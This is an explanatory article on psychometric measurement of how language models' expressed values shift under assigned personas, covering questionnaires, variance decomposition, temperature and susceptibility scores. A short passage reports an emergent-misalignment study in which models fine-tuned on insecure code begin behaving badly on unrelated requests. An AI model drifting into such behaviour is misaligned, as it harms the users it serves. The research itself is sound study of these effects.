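# Measuring which values of a language model change with an assigned or stated identity

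## What is measured when a model's values are tested under different identities

Researchers study the values a large language model expresses by giving it questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, then repeating the questions while assigning it different identities. "Value" here means a regular pattern in the answers. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats such patterns as behavior and makes no claim about a psychological state behind them.

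Take the statement "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", which a respondent rates from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A researcher puts it to a model three times. The first prompt holds only the statement and the scale. The second also tells the model to play a retired widow of 74 who goes to Mass every morning, and the third a student of 22 who is an atheist. Suppose the answers come back as 2, 5 and 1. The researcher then swaps in another statement, "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", and gets 5, 5 and 5. (These ratings, like all the ratings and scores below, are invented for illustration.)

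The widow and the student are personas, descriptions of a person whom the model is told to play. A persona is one kind of identity cue, which is any text that signals who is answering or who is asking. The answers to the bare prompt form the no-persona baseline. Each statement is an item, and a value dimension is a group of items that researchers score together as one value. The chastity item belongs to a dimension called Purity and the animal item to one called Harm. In this made-up case, Purity changed with the persona and Harm did not, though six answers are far too few to establish either result.

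### The two questionnaires

Most of the studies draw on two instruments. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) to measure five "foundations" of moral judgment: Harm, Fairness, Ingroup (loyalty to one's own group), Authority and Purity. It has six questions for each foundation, plus two unscored questions used to detect people who are not paying attention. One of those two is about whether being good at math matters to right and wrong. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant each consideration is to moral judgment, such as whether someone was cruel. In the second half, they agree or disagree with statements like the two above. Both halves use a scale from 0 to 5, so a foundation's total runs from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on Harm and 12.6 on Purity. Studies of models often report the average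 per item instead, which would make those figures about 3.4 and 2.1.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. Each item describes a person, for example someone who tries to follow the customs handed down by religion or family, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses. On that form 1 means "very much like me", so researchers who want higher scores to mean more important values have to invert the ratings before scoring.

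The portraits measure the values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which Ye and colleagues describe as the one that model studies use most. Schwartz defined values as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. His original theory has ten: Self-Direction, Stimulation, Hedonism, Achievement, Power, Security, Conformity, Tradition, Benevolence and Universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. One action can usually serve two neighboring values. For example, a person who seeks personal success (Achievement) often gains control over others (Power). Power conflicts with Universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, and Security, Conformity and Tradition conflict with Self-Direction and Stimulation.

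Researchers can use the circle to check whether a persona's effects on different values fit together, which a plain list of values would not allow. If the devout widow persona raises a model's Tradition score, it should also raise Conformity somewhat and lower Stimulation. If a persona raises both Tradition and Stimulation, it has changed the model's answers, but not in the pattern the theory predicts for a person.

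The boundaries between values are partly a convention. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle of values to the continuum of colors and divides it into 19 narrower values instead of ten. The matching questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers using the 21-item version could distinguish only seven values in European data and had to merge some neighboring ones. The moral foundations have a similar weakness. *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that existing models of the moral foundations questionnaire's structure fit human answers poorly. A dimension's score may therefore average over items that do not belong together, so a researcher who wants to know what changed should keep the answers to each item.

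Studies also alter the instruments to suit a model. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) puts both questionnaires on one scale from 1, "not at all like me", to 6, "very much like me". *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) keeps the original 0 to 5 scale for the moral items, so a score of 4 on those items is not equivalent across the two studies. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) supplies separate male and female forms of the portraits in many languages. A researcher who matches the form to the persona's sex changes the wording along with the persona.

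### The data table

Whatever the instrument, the raw material is a long table with one row for each answer.

| Persona | Item | Wording | Option order | Repeat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | chastity (Purity) | original | 0 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| widow | chastity (Purity) | original | 0 to 5 | 1 | 5 |
| widow | chastity (Purity) | original | 0 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| widow | chastity (Purity) | original | 5 to 0 | 1 | 5 |
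| widow | chastity (Purity) | reworded | 0 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| student | chastity (Purity) | original | 0 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| student | animal (Harm) | original | 0 to 5 | 1 | 5 |

Any column before the last could explain a difference between two answers. If the widow always saw the scale running upward and the student always saw it running downward, a model that tends to pick the last option would appear to respond to the persona. Varying the columns independently avoids this problem but takes many requests. Costa and colleagues used 100 personas, 30 items and 10 repeats, or 30,000 requests per model with a single wording. Three wordings and two option orders would raise that to 180,000. Some designs need another column. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) held a short simulated conversation about chess, grammar or another unrelated topic before each question, so their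 table also records the topic.

A little notation, adapted from Costa and colleagues, makes the later measures easier to write. Let *p* stand for the persona, *q* for the item and *i* for the repeat, so that y(p, q, i) is one answer. All the repeated answers of one persona to one item, at a fixed wording and option order, form a cell. With *n* repeats, the cell has a mean and a variance:

μ(p, q) = (1/n) × Σ y(p, q, i)

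σ²(p, q) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ (y(p, q, i) − μ(p, q))²

Suppose the widow answers the chastity item ten times and gives seven 4s, two 5s and one 3. The mean is 4.1. The squared distances from it add up to 2.90, and dividing by 9 gives a within-persona variance of 0.32 for this item. Comparing μ(p, q) across personas gives the across-persona variance, whose formula is given with the splitting of variance. The within-persona variance also limits how small a persona effect the experiment can detect. The standard error of the widow's mean is the square root of 0.32/10, or about 0.18, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 between her mean and the student's, but not a gap of 3.

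### Where the chance comes from

Repeats differ because a model does not compute one answer. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word fragment, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them. A setting called temperature, written T, controls the conversion. If z(k) is the logit of the rating k, then

probability of k = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(m)/T),

where the sum runs over all the ratings m on the scale. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores, so the favorite wins nearly every time. In the limit of zero the model always gives its top-scoring answer, which engineers call greedy decoding.

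Sampling temperature affects the mean rating under each persona as well as the spread of ratings, so a persona effect is hard to interpret unless the temperature is stated. Suppose that the logit for 4 is one unit higher than the logit for 5 under the widow's persona and one unit lower under the student's, and that the other ratings have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 4 about 73% of the time and 5 about 27% as the widow, for a mean of 4.27. Its mean as the student is 4.73, so the persona effect is 0.46 points. At a temperature of 0.1, the means are almost exactly 4 and 5, and the effect is more than twice as large. A low temperature can also hide an effect. If the logit for 4 is higher than the logit for 5 by one unit under one persona and by three under another, the means differ by 0.22 at a temperature of 1 and by almost nothing at 0.1.

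A researcher can estimate the probabilities of a model's answers by repeated sampling (sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers) or read them directly from the model. Costa and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with the rating, then computed the cell's mean and variance from the probabilities of the six digits at that position, with no repeats. This method is precise and takes little compute where the company exposes the probabilities, but some may still be missing. The OpenAI interface they used returned only the 20 most likely fragments, and when a digit was missing from the list, they gave it the lowest probability on it.

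Companies have since restricted much of this for newer models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that sets a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 5 returns an error, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may set. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers posted an error message saying that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one developer still got some from GPT-5.1. With these Claude models, researchers are left with repeated sampling at the default temperature. Costa and colleagues ran their main comparison at a temperature of 0.1, so a difference between their figures and those for a newer Claude model could come from the temperature as well as the model. When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning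 can also differ between repeats and change the rating, which adds another source of spread.

### Three senses of "stable"

A claim that a model's values are stable can mean that their level stays the same, that their place in an order stays the same, or that the choices expressing them stay the same. Here are dimension scores for the model from the opening, as averages per item:

| Value dimension | No persona | Widow | Student |
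|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Authority | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Purity | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Only Fairness has a stable level across the columns. Authority ranges over 1.9 points and Purity over 2.5. But the order is stable, since every column puts Fairness first, Authority second and Purity third. The order can also change when the levels barely do. If two dimensions score 4.5 and 4.4, a shift of a tenth of a point in each, in opposite directions, swaps them.

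Kovač and colleagues take two kinds of order stability from psychology. Rank-order stability is whether different people keep the same order on one value, such as whether Jack always values Tradition more than Jane does. Profile stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, is whether one person's values keep the same order, such as whether Jack always values Tradition more than Benevolence. Their study varied the topic of the preceding conversation. The widow's Purity score could drop from 3.6 to 2.6 after a chat about chess and still rank above the student's score of 1.1.

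The scoring method can affect whether a value's level appears to change. For comparing priorities, GESIS recommends centering, which subtracts a respondent's average over all items from each value score, so that a person who rates everything highly does not seem to hold every value more strongly. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's reason for measuring relative importance, which is that trade-offs between values influence behavior. But when personas differ on only a few items, centering can make unchanged values appear to change. Suppose the widow's persona raises the two Tradition items on the 21-item form from 2 to 5 and changes nothing else. Her overall average rises by 6/21, or 0.29, so the centered score of each of the other nine values falls by 0.29. Raw scores are therefore needed alongside centered ones to show which values stayed the same.

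Measuring whether a model's choices are stable requires a different kind of test. Suppose the model scores 4.5 on Fairness both as the widow and as the student, and a manager then asks it whether to hire a nephew or a better-qualified stranger. The model could still recommend the nephew as the widow and the stranger as the student. Ye and colleagues describe several formats that come closer to such choices, including requests for advice, moral dilemmas taken from Reddit and simulations in which the model acts as an agent. Kovač and colleagues added behavioral tasks to their questionnaire to find out whether conclusions from the questionnaire carry over to the tasks.

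### When movement is wanted

Whether a model's expressed values should change with its assigned identity depends on what the model is used for. A social scientist who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs its answers about chastity to differ between the widow and the student. If the answers are the same, the simulation has failed, however consistent the model looks. But the widow's answer should not depend on whether the preceding conversation was about chess. Kovač and colleagues hold that the expressed values of simulated people should follow the assigned persona and ignore an unrelated topic. They suggest that for an assistant that has to resist misuse, it may be better if the values do not change even when a user assigns a persona.

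One model usually serves both purposes, so a single figure for its overall stability is of little use to either group. Both need to know which value dimensions change and under which identity cues. A dimension is persona-sensitive when the model's answers on it change with the cue by more than chance and wording can explain. A researcher can call a dimension persona-invariant only after showing that the answers stay within a stated margin across a stated set of cues. Many dimensions may fit neither label, because a small experiment can fail to detect a change that exists.

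Safety-relevant judgments are the clearest example of values that should not change with an assigned identity, and their questionnaire scores are the easiest to misread. A model voicing a cruel character for a novelist performs well if it rates the animal item 0. It fails badly if the same persona leads it to tell a user how to hurt a real animal, but the questionnaire score is 0 in both cases.

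## Splitting the variance of answers among personas, questions and chance

To find out how much a persona matters, researchers divide the variance in a table of answers among its possible sources: the persona, the item, the wording, combinations of these, and chance. The division is simplest in a crossed design, where every persona answers every item in every wording. With *w* for the wording, the model for one answer is

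y(p, q, w, i) = m + P(p) + Q(q) + W(w) + PQ(p, q) + PW(p, w) + QW(q, w) + e(p, q, w, i)

The grand mean is m. P(p) is persona p's average answer minus the grand mean, and Q(q) and W(w) are the same differences for item q and wording w. The paired terms are interactions. For example, PQ(p, q) is the part of persona p's answer to item q that the persona's general tendency and the item's general level do not predict. The residual, e, contains the three-way interaction and the chance differences between repeats.

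The invented ratings from the widow and the student show why the interactions matter. The widow rated the chastity item 5 and the animal item 5, and the student rated them 1 and 5. The grand mean is 4. The widow averages one point above it and the student one point below, while the chastity item averages one point below it and the animal item one point above. If these effects simply added up, the student would rate chastity 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the animal item 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. The student's actual ratings, 1 and 5, each differ from these by one point, which is the interaction. The widow's ratings also differ by one point each. Persona, item and interaction each contribute a variance of 1, so comparing only the personas' averages would miss half of the variance that the personas cause.

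Among people, the interaction between person and item can be much larger than the general tendency to answer high or low. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analyzed answers from 2,057 people who had responded to the same questions twice. After subtracting each item's average, they attributed 6.4% of the remaining variance to the general tendency, 54.8% to stable reactions of particular people to particular items, and 38.8% to noise. A model's persona could likewise raise some items in a dimension and lower others without changing the dimension's average.

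### The persona share of one dimension

For a single value dimension, the simplest split has only two parts. Let one run be one pass through the dimension's items, with their average as the run's score. If each of N personas completes n runs, μ(p) is persona p's mean score, and σ² is the within-persona variance averaged over the personas, then

A = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (μ(p) − μ̄)² − σ²/n

persona share = A / (A + σ²)

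A is the variance across personas, corrected for noise. Each persona's mean comes from a limited number of runs, so even if every persona had the same effect, the observed means would differ, with a variance of about σ²/n.

In this example, four personas have ten runs each and a within-persona variance of 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. (A shorter scale could put a persona's mean at the top or bottom, where its answers could not vary.) The observed means on one dimension are 5, 5, 5 and 4. Their average is 4.75, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.75, which divided by 3 gives 0.25. Subtracting the noise term, 1/10, gives an A of 0.15, so the persona share is 0.15/1.15. The same steps give the second row below.

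| Observed means | Variance of the means | After subtracting 0.1 | Persona share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 13% | 0% to 77% |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 81% | 53% to 98% |

The correction matters most when the persona effect is small. Without it, the first share would be 20%, while the second would barely change. The intervals, which assume normally distributed effects, are very wide because there are only four personas. Chance alone would produce means as different as 5, 5, 5 and 4 more than one time in twenty, so the first dimension does not yet count as persona-sensitive. When the observed variance is smaller than the noise term, A is negative. Researchers usually report negative values as zero, but doing this before averaging over many dimensions makes the average too high.

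*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the same measure under its statistical name, the intraclass correlation. The paper applies it to seven features of the language that models produce in character, with three samples per persona. The average share of variance due to persona was 0.505 for Qwen3-4B and 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her. Most of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's language therefore came from sampling noise, which a reader who saw one sample per persona could easily have mistaken for differences between characters.

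The persona share depends on which variances the total includes, so researchers have to state them. Suppose the answers on one dimension have variances of 0.60 for persona, 0.40 for persona by item, 0.20 for persona by wording, 0.10 for chance, 1.20 for item and zero for the other terms. The persona share is 24% of the total variance, or 46% if the total leaves out the differences between items, which are the same for every persona. If the researcher also counts the persona-by-item interaction as an effect of the persona, the share rises from 46% to 77%.

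### How many repeats, wordings and personas a study needs

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, uses a split like this to plan a study. It treats each source of variation as a facet, a set of conditions that the researcher samples from, such as the possible wordings of an item. The researcher estimates each facet's variance in a pilot study and can then predict how reliable a score would be with any other number of items, wordings or repeats, because averaging over k conditions divides a facet's variance by k.

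If the aim is to tell the personas apart on a dimension, the reliability of a score averaged over I items, V wordings and n repeats is

G = σ²(P) / [σ²(P) + σ²(PQ)/I + σ²(PW)/V + σ²(e)/(I × V × n)]

With the variances above, a design with six items, one wording and ten repeats takes 60 requests per persona and gives a G of 0.69. A design with six items, three wordings and a single repeat takes 18 requests and gives 0.81. Repeats reduce only the last term, which was already tiny, so adding more would not raise the one-wording design above 0.69. The formula applies when the researcher wants to generalize to other items measuring the same value. Someone interested only in these six items would not count the persona-by-item term as error.

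Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar trade-off in a study without personas. Three judge models rated 141 answers that Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had given on a safety benchmark. Terms involving the choice of judge contributed 73% of the variance, and wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Messing predicted that moving from one judge and one wording to three of each, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many requests. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times the original number of requests. Wording might matter more in a persona study, which is a reason to run a pilot before deciding how to allocate the requests.

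When only the number of repeats remains to be decided, a reliability of 0.80 requires four times the within-persona variance divided by A. The dimension with means of 5, 5, 5 and 4 would need 27 repeats, and the dimension with means of 1, 3, 4 and 6 would need one. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends this rule for studies of the brands that models recommend. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and had to withdraw an earlier set of fixed repeat counts because they came from synthetic data. The corrected analysis illustrates that it takes more repeats to tell similar things apart. Five repeats gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question to Gemini.

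Adding personas improves the estimate of the across-persona variance. With N personas, the relative standard error of that estimate is about the square root of 2/(N − 1) if the effects are roughly normal, so it is about 82% with four personas and 14% with 100. Adding personas does not increase G, because each persona's score is as noisy as before.

### Susceptibility and robustness in 15 models

In late 2025, Costa and colleagues measured across-persona and within-persona variation separately. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and five models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek V3 date from 2024, so their results are of historical interest. The study used the design described earlier, with 100 personas, 30 moral foundations items and ten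 repeats, at a temperature of 0.1.

Their susceptibility score, S, starts from the spread of the persona means on one item:

τ(q)² = (1/N) × Σ (μ(p, q) − μ̄(q))²

S is the average of τ(q) over the items. Robustness, R, is 1 divided by the within-persona standard deviation averaged over all personas and items. Because S is computed item by item, it includes the persona-by-item interaction as well as the persona's general effect. S is not normalized, so it is measured in rating points rather than as a share.

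The main results use the mean and spread of each cell's ten answers. For models that reveal their probabilities, the same quantities are

μ(p, q) = Σ k × prob(k)

σ²(p, q) = Σ (k − μ(p, q))² × prob(k)

where the sums run over the ratings k from 0 to 5. This method has no sampling noise, so its across-persona variance needs no correction.

R ranged from 3.27 for DeepSeek V3 to 107.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 33-fold difference. S varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 1.6-fold difference. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the 15 models (r = −0.03). The last three columns below are calculated from the published scores.

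| Model | R | S | Within-persona standard deviation | Noise term as a share of S² | Approximate persona share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 | 0.009 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.1% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.9% | 84% |

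Costa and colleagues did not subtract the noise term from S, but the table shows that doing so would have made little difference. These figures are approximate, because squaring an average standard deviation understates the average variance when some cells are much noisier than others. But even if all of DeepSeek V3's noise were in a quarter of its cells, the noise term would be less than 8% of S².

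The 33-fold difference in R looks smaller in rating points. A cell's standard deviation is 0.32 when nine of its ten answers are the same and the tenth is one point off. DeepSeek V3's average is about what it would be if every cell varied that much. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average is what it would be if one cell in 34 varied that much and the rest did not vary.

The ratio also depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose one model's most likely rating is 0.5 logits above the next in every cell, and another model's is 1 logit above. Their robustness scores, R, are about 12 and 148 at a temperature of 0.1, but 2.1 and 2.3 at a temperature of 1. A low temperature therefore turns a modest difference in confidence into a large difference in R, and R goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero.

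Costa and colleagues used the probability method to plot both scores for the five OpenAI models at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. R fell steeply as the temperature rose, and S changed more moderately. For the smallest models, they also collected fifty repeats per cell at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these agreed well with the curves. The robustness curves did not cross, so the five models rank in the same order throughout that range. The gaps between them vary with temperature, and the 33-fold figure comes from a temperature below the plotted range.

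### Results by moral foundation

Averaging the published figures over the 15 models gives this picture of the five value dimensions, on the scale from 0 to 5:

| Value dimension | No-persona baseline | S | Within-persona standard deviation | S as a share of the largest possible spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.11 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 33% |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 34% |
| Ingroup | 2.53 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 36% |
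| Authority | 2.55 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 34% |
| Purity | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 40% |

Fairness had a lower S than Ingroup, Authority and Purity in all 15 models, and Harm did in all but GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, a traditionalist who insists on celebrating Christmas only in December scored 4.40 on Purity, averaged across the models, and a skeptical statistician scored 1.02. On Harm they scored 4.20 and 2.91.

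The last column suggests that the questionnaire's scale, rather than firmer views about harm and fairness, could explain much of why answers on those dimensions vary less across personas. On a scale from 0 to 5, personas whose average is m cannot have a standard deviation above the square root of m × (5 − m). An average of 4.41 therefore leaves much less room for spread than one near the middle, and a persona that cared even more about fairness could hardly score higher. If the no-persona baseline is a fair stand-in for the average over personas, the standard deviations on all five dimensions are between 33% and 40% of their maximum. Purity still comes out highest, but most of the gap between Fairness and Authority disappears.

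Costa and colleagues also checked whether the more robust models were less susceptible on each foundation. Only Purity showed signs of this (r = −0.49, p = 0.07), which is weak evidence given that it was one of five tests.

### Whether training sets the two scores

Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly determines robustness (R) and pre-training mainly determines susceptibility (S). They grouped models into families by developer and found that family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of R, while model size showed no systematic effect. Family accounted for 54% of the variance in S, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). They reason that developers train on similar text but make different assistants, so a score that hardly varies between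 developers must come from the text.

This guess is plausible, but the design cannot test it. Models from one company share pre-training data and post-training methods, so a family effect could come from either. A non-significant result also doesn't show that family has no effect on S. With 15 models in six families, about 36% of the variance would fall between families on average by chance alone, and a test this small would often miss a real difference. S may also vary little simply because every model played the same 100 personas and answered on the same six-point scale.

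Comparing a model before and after training is a more direct test. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including OLMo-3, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.1. They changed one of 57 persona attributes at a time and measured the change in the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B. The average effect after post-training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its size before, depending on the pair.

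Some of that could be a general increase in confidence, which multiplies all the log odds just as a lower temperature does, but the changes were uneven. The first stage of OLMo-3's post-training strengthened the persona effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. To test whether this unevenness was systematic, Zhou and colleagues predicted answers to new questions, once with a single multiplier for all effects and once with a separate multiplier for each combination. The separate multipliers predicted answers significantly better in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 under the strictest test, so in those models at least, post-training changed which attributes matter. The experiment used forced choices and small models, so it does not show how much S would change in a large commercial model.

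Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used S itself to study emergent misalignment in larger models. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as computer code with security holes, begins to behave badly on unrelated requests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on insecure code, fine-tuned matched controls on secure code, and repeated the test with the same 100 personas. Insecure code raised S by an average of 70% (range 37% to 112%) and lowered R by 75%. Secure code also lowered R by 60%, so much of the drop in R comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

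These results contradict a strong version of the pre-training claim, because fine-tuning alone changed S by more than the differences between most of the 15 original models. A weaker version, that ordinary fine-tuning often changes susceptibility little, may still be true. On a personality questionnaire instead of the moral one, fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code changed S by only 1%, compared with 88% for insecure code. In two Qwen models, fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice raised S by only 4% to 16%, and several increases were small compared with their standard errors.

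S can rise because a model gives more extreme ratings, even if it does not portray people more distinctly. If one persona's rating goes from 2 to 0 and another's from 3 to 5, the gap between them grows from one point to five. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after training on insecure code. The misaligned models' answers to repeated questions also varied more. In 109 of GPT-4o's 3,000 cells, the repeated ratings differed by at least four points, compared with none before fine-tuning.

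Costa and Vicente call this pattern persona-model collapse, meaning that the model gets worse at representing different characters and keeping them apart. They found some support inside Qwen3-235B, where the internal states for 1,000 personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The effective number of directions in the final layer was 10.5% below the original model's, a change about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure control. They trained only one model per condition, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Still, collapse would explain why S rose as persona portrayal got worse, which is a good reason to look at the distribution of ratings before interpreting S. Variance also treats every step on the rating scale as equal, an assumption that entropy scores avoid.

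### Why the share depends on the sampled personas

In published studies, the share of variance explained by persona ranges from under 4% to over 90%. At the low end, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, had models, mainly Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, play synthetic police officers. The model read a realistic policing scenario and chose among six reasonable responses, each expressing a different personality trait. The persona accounted for 3.75% of the variance, the scenario for 38.93% and the residual for 57.32%. The persona effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

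The persona's share of the variance was at the high end in *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told the models to play someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and a fourth condition had no persona. Each model then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in these scores, the model for 0.3%, the prompt format for 0.5% and the residual for 6.8%. When other models rated a story that the character had written, the persona's share was 89.5%.

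The two studies split different totals, which explains a little of the contrast. The police study includes differences between scenarios in its total variance, while the ADHD study adds its 12 items into one score before splitting the variance. Leaving out the scenario term raises the police study's figure only to about 6%.

Most of the rest probably comes from the personas. The ADHD descriptions nearly state the answers to the ADHD questions, and the researchers chose them to be far apart. The average scores for the three symptom levels were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. These means and the published spread within each level give a persona share of about 94%. Dropping the low-symptom persona lowers it to 71%. With the same models and the same spread within each level, but with the three averages a tenth as far apart, the share would be 14%.

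A persona share therefore depends on the personas, the questionnaire and the temperature as well as the model, so two models can be compared on it only if the other three are the same. The 100 personas in the moral foundations study are mostly defined by jobs and hobbies, such as an iOS developer and a jazz pianist, and a few are religious or traditional. A set of preachers and militant atheists would almost certainly have produced a higher S on Purity. If studies published the variances themselves, in squared rating points, along with the full list of personas, readers could see whether a high share comes from large persona effects or from little noise.

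### When persona effects differ between models

The police study's residual is too large to be noise, since repeated runs gave nearly identical choices. Yost and colleagues therefore attribute much of it to further structure in the behavior. The obvious candidate is an interaction between persona and scenario. For example, an officer who avoids conflict may act like any other when filling in a report but very differently in a fight. Even when repeated runs do vary, that variation may not explain the whole residual. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), variation between repeated calls to GPT-5-mini could account for only about two thirds of what the persona's attributes left unexplained.

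The ADHD study's split also leaves out interaction terms, although its published averages show that interactions exist. For the moderate persona, describing the symptoms with numerical ratings gave a lower average score than ordinary text (15.1 against 21.1), but for the high persona it gave a higher one (30.1 against 28.2). These opposite effects partly cancel when averaged, which helps explain why prompt format accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. The 0.3% attributed to the model is misleading for a similar reason. As the moderate persona, Claude averaged 15.7 and GPT OSS 22.1. A follow-up study in a school setting, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), reports that the model family substantially changes how strongly a persona comes through.

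A split can also count the interaction between persona and model as part of the persona's share. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge which of two answers was kinder, without being told the source of either, and computed scores from the judgments. One experiment scored five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3), each with five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The researchers attributed 79% of the variance in the 25 scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and concluded that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

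The formula behind those figures splits the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between the models' averages + average variance within each model

Chang and colleagues call the second part the persona's. But scores within a model can differ because a persona has the same effect on every model, or because it affects this model differently from the others. The second part includes both. An extreme case makes this clear:

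| | Neutral | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 |

All of the variance comes from the interaction between model and persona. The formula assigns 100% of it to the persona because both models average 3. Both personas also average 3, so a researcher who started from the personas' averages would assign 100% of it to the model.

In EigenBench, then, the personas' shared effect accounts for at most 79% of the variance. The 21% for models is hard to interpret without a separate estimate of the interaction. If the 25 scores were unrelated random numbers, the models' averages would still account for about 17% of the variance, since each is an average of only five scores. If the personas had a large shared effect, chance would contribute less than 17%, and the 21% would be better evidence of lasting differences between models.

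The same 25 scores can show how large the shared effect is. The variance of the five persona averages measures the personas' contribution, the variance of the five model averages measures the models' contribution, and the remaining variance combines the persona-model interaction with measurement error. Separating the interaction from the error would take a second, independent set of judgments.

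## Entropy and divergence scores for each value dimension

Entropy treats the ratings as separate categories and measures only how evenly the answers spread over them. If p(k) is the share of answers that choose option k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(k) × log2 p(k)

where options that nobody chose add nothing. On a six-point scale, H is 0 when every answer is the same, 1 when the answers split evenly between two options, and log2 6, or 2.585, when all six options are equally common.

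Lee and colleagues used this formula to score how little each value dimension varies across personas. They queried seven models between April and June 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The study did not appear until July 2026, at a computational linguistics conference, so its results are of historical interest.

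The researchers generated three sets of 200 personas and gave each model both the moral foundations questionnaire and Schwartz's 57-item PVQ-RR. Each persona randomly combined an age, sex, income, family situation, education, job, ethnic group, religion and country. Every value of an attribute was equally likely, which kept the groups similar in size but produced some unusual people. One was a divorced 33-year-old Muslim farm manager, born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest income level and only early childhood education. Averages over such personas do not describe any real population, but they can still show whether a model's answers change. Each persona answered each item once, at the default settings, and Claude 3 Haiku converted the written replies into ratings. On average, about 60% of the answers were the same option.

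### The Inertia Index and the steerability score

The Inertia Index applies the entropy formula to all the answers that the personas gave on one dimension:

Inertia Index = 1 − H / log2 6

The score is 1 when all the answers are the same and 0 when they are spread evenly over the six options. Lee and colleagues also report the share of answers in the two most common options, which is easier to picture.

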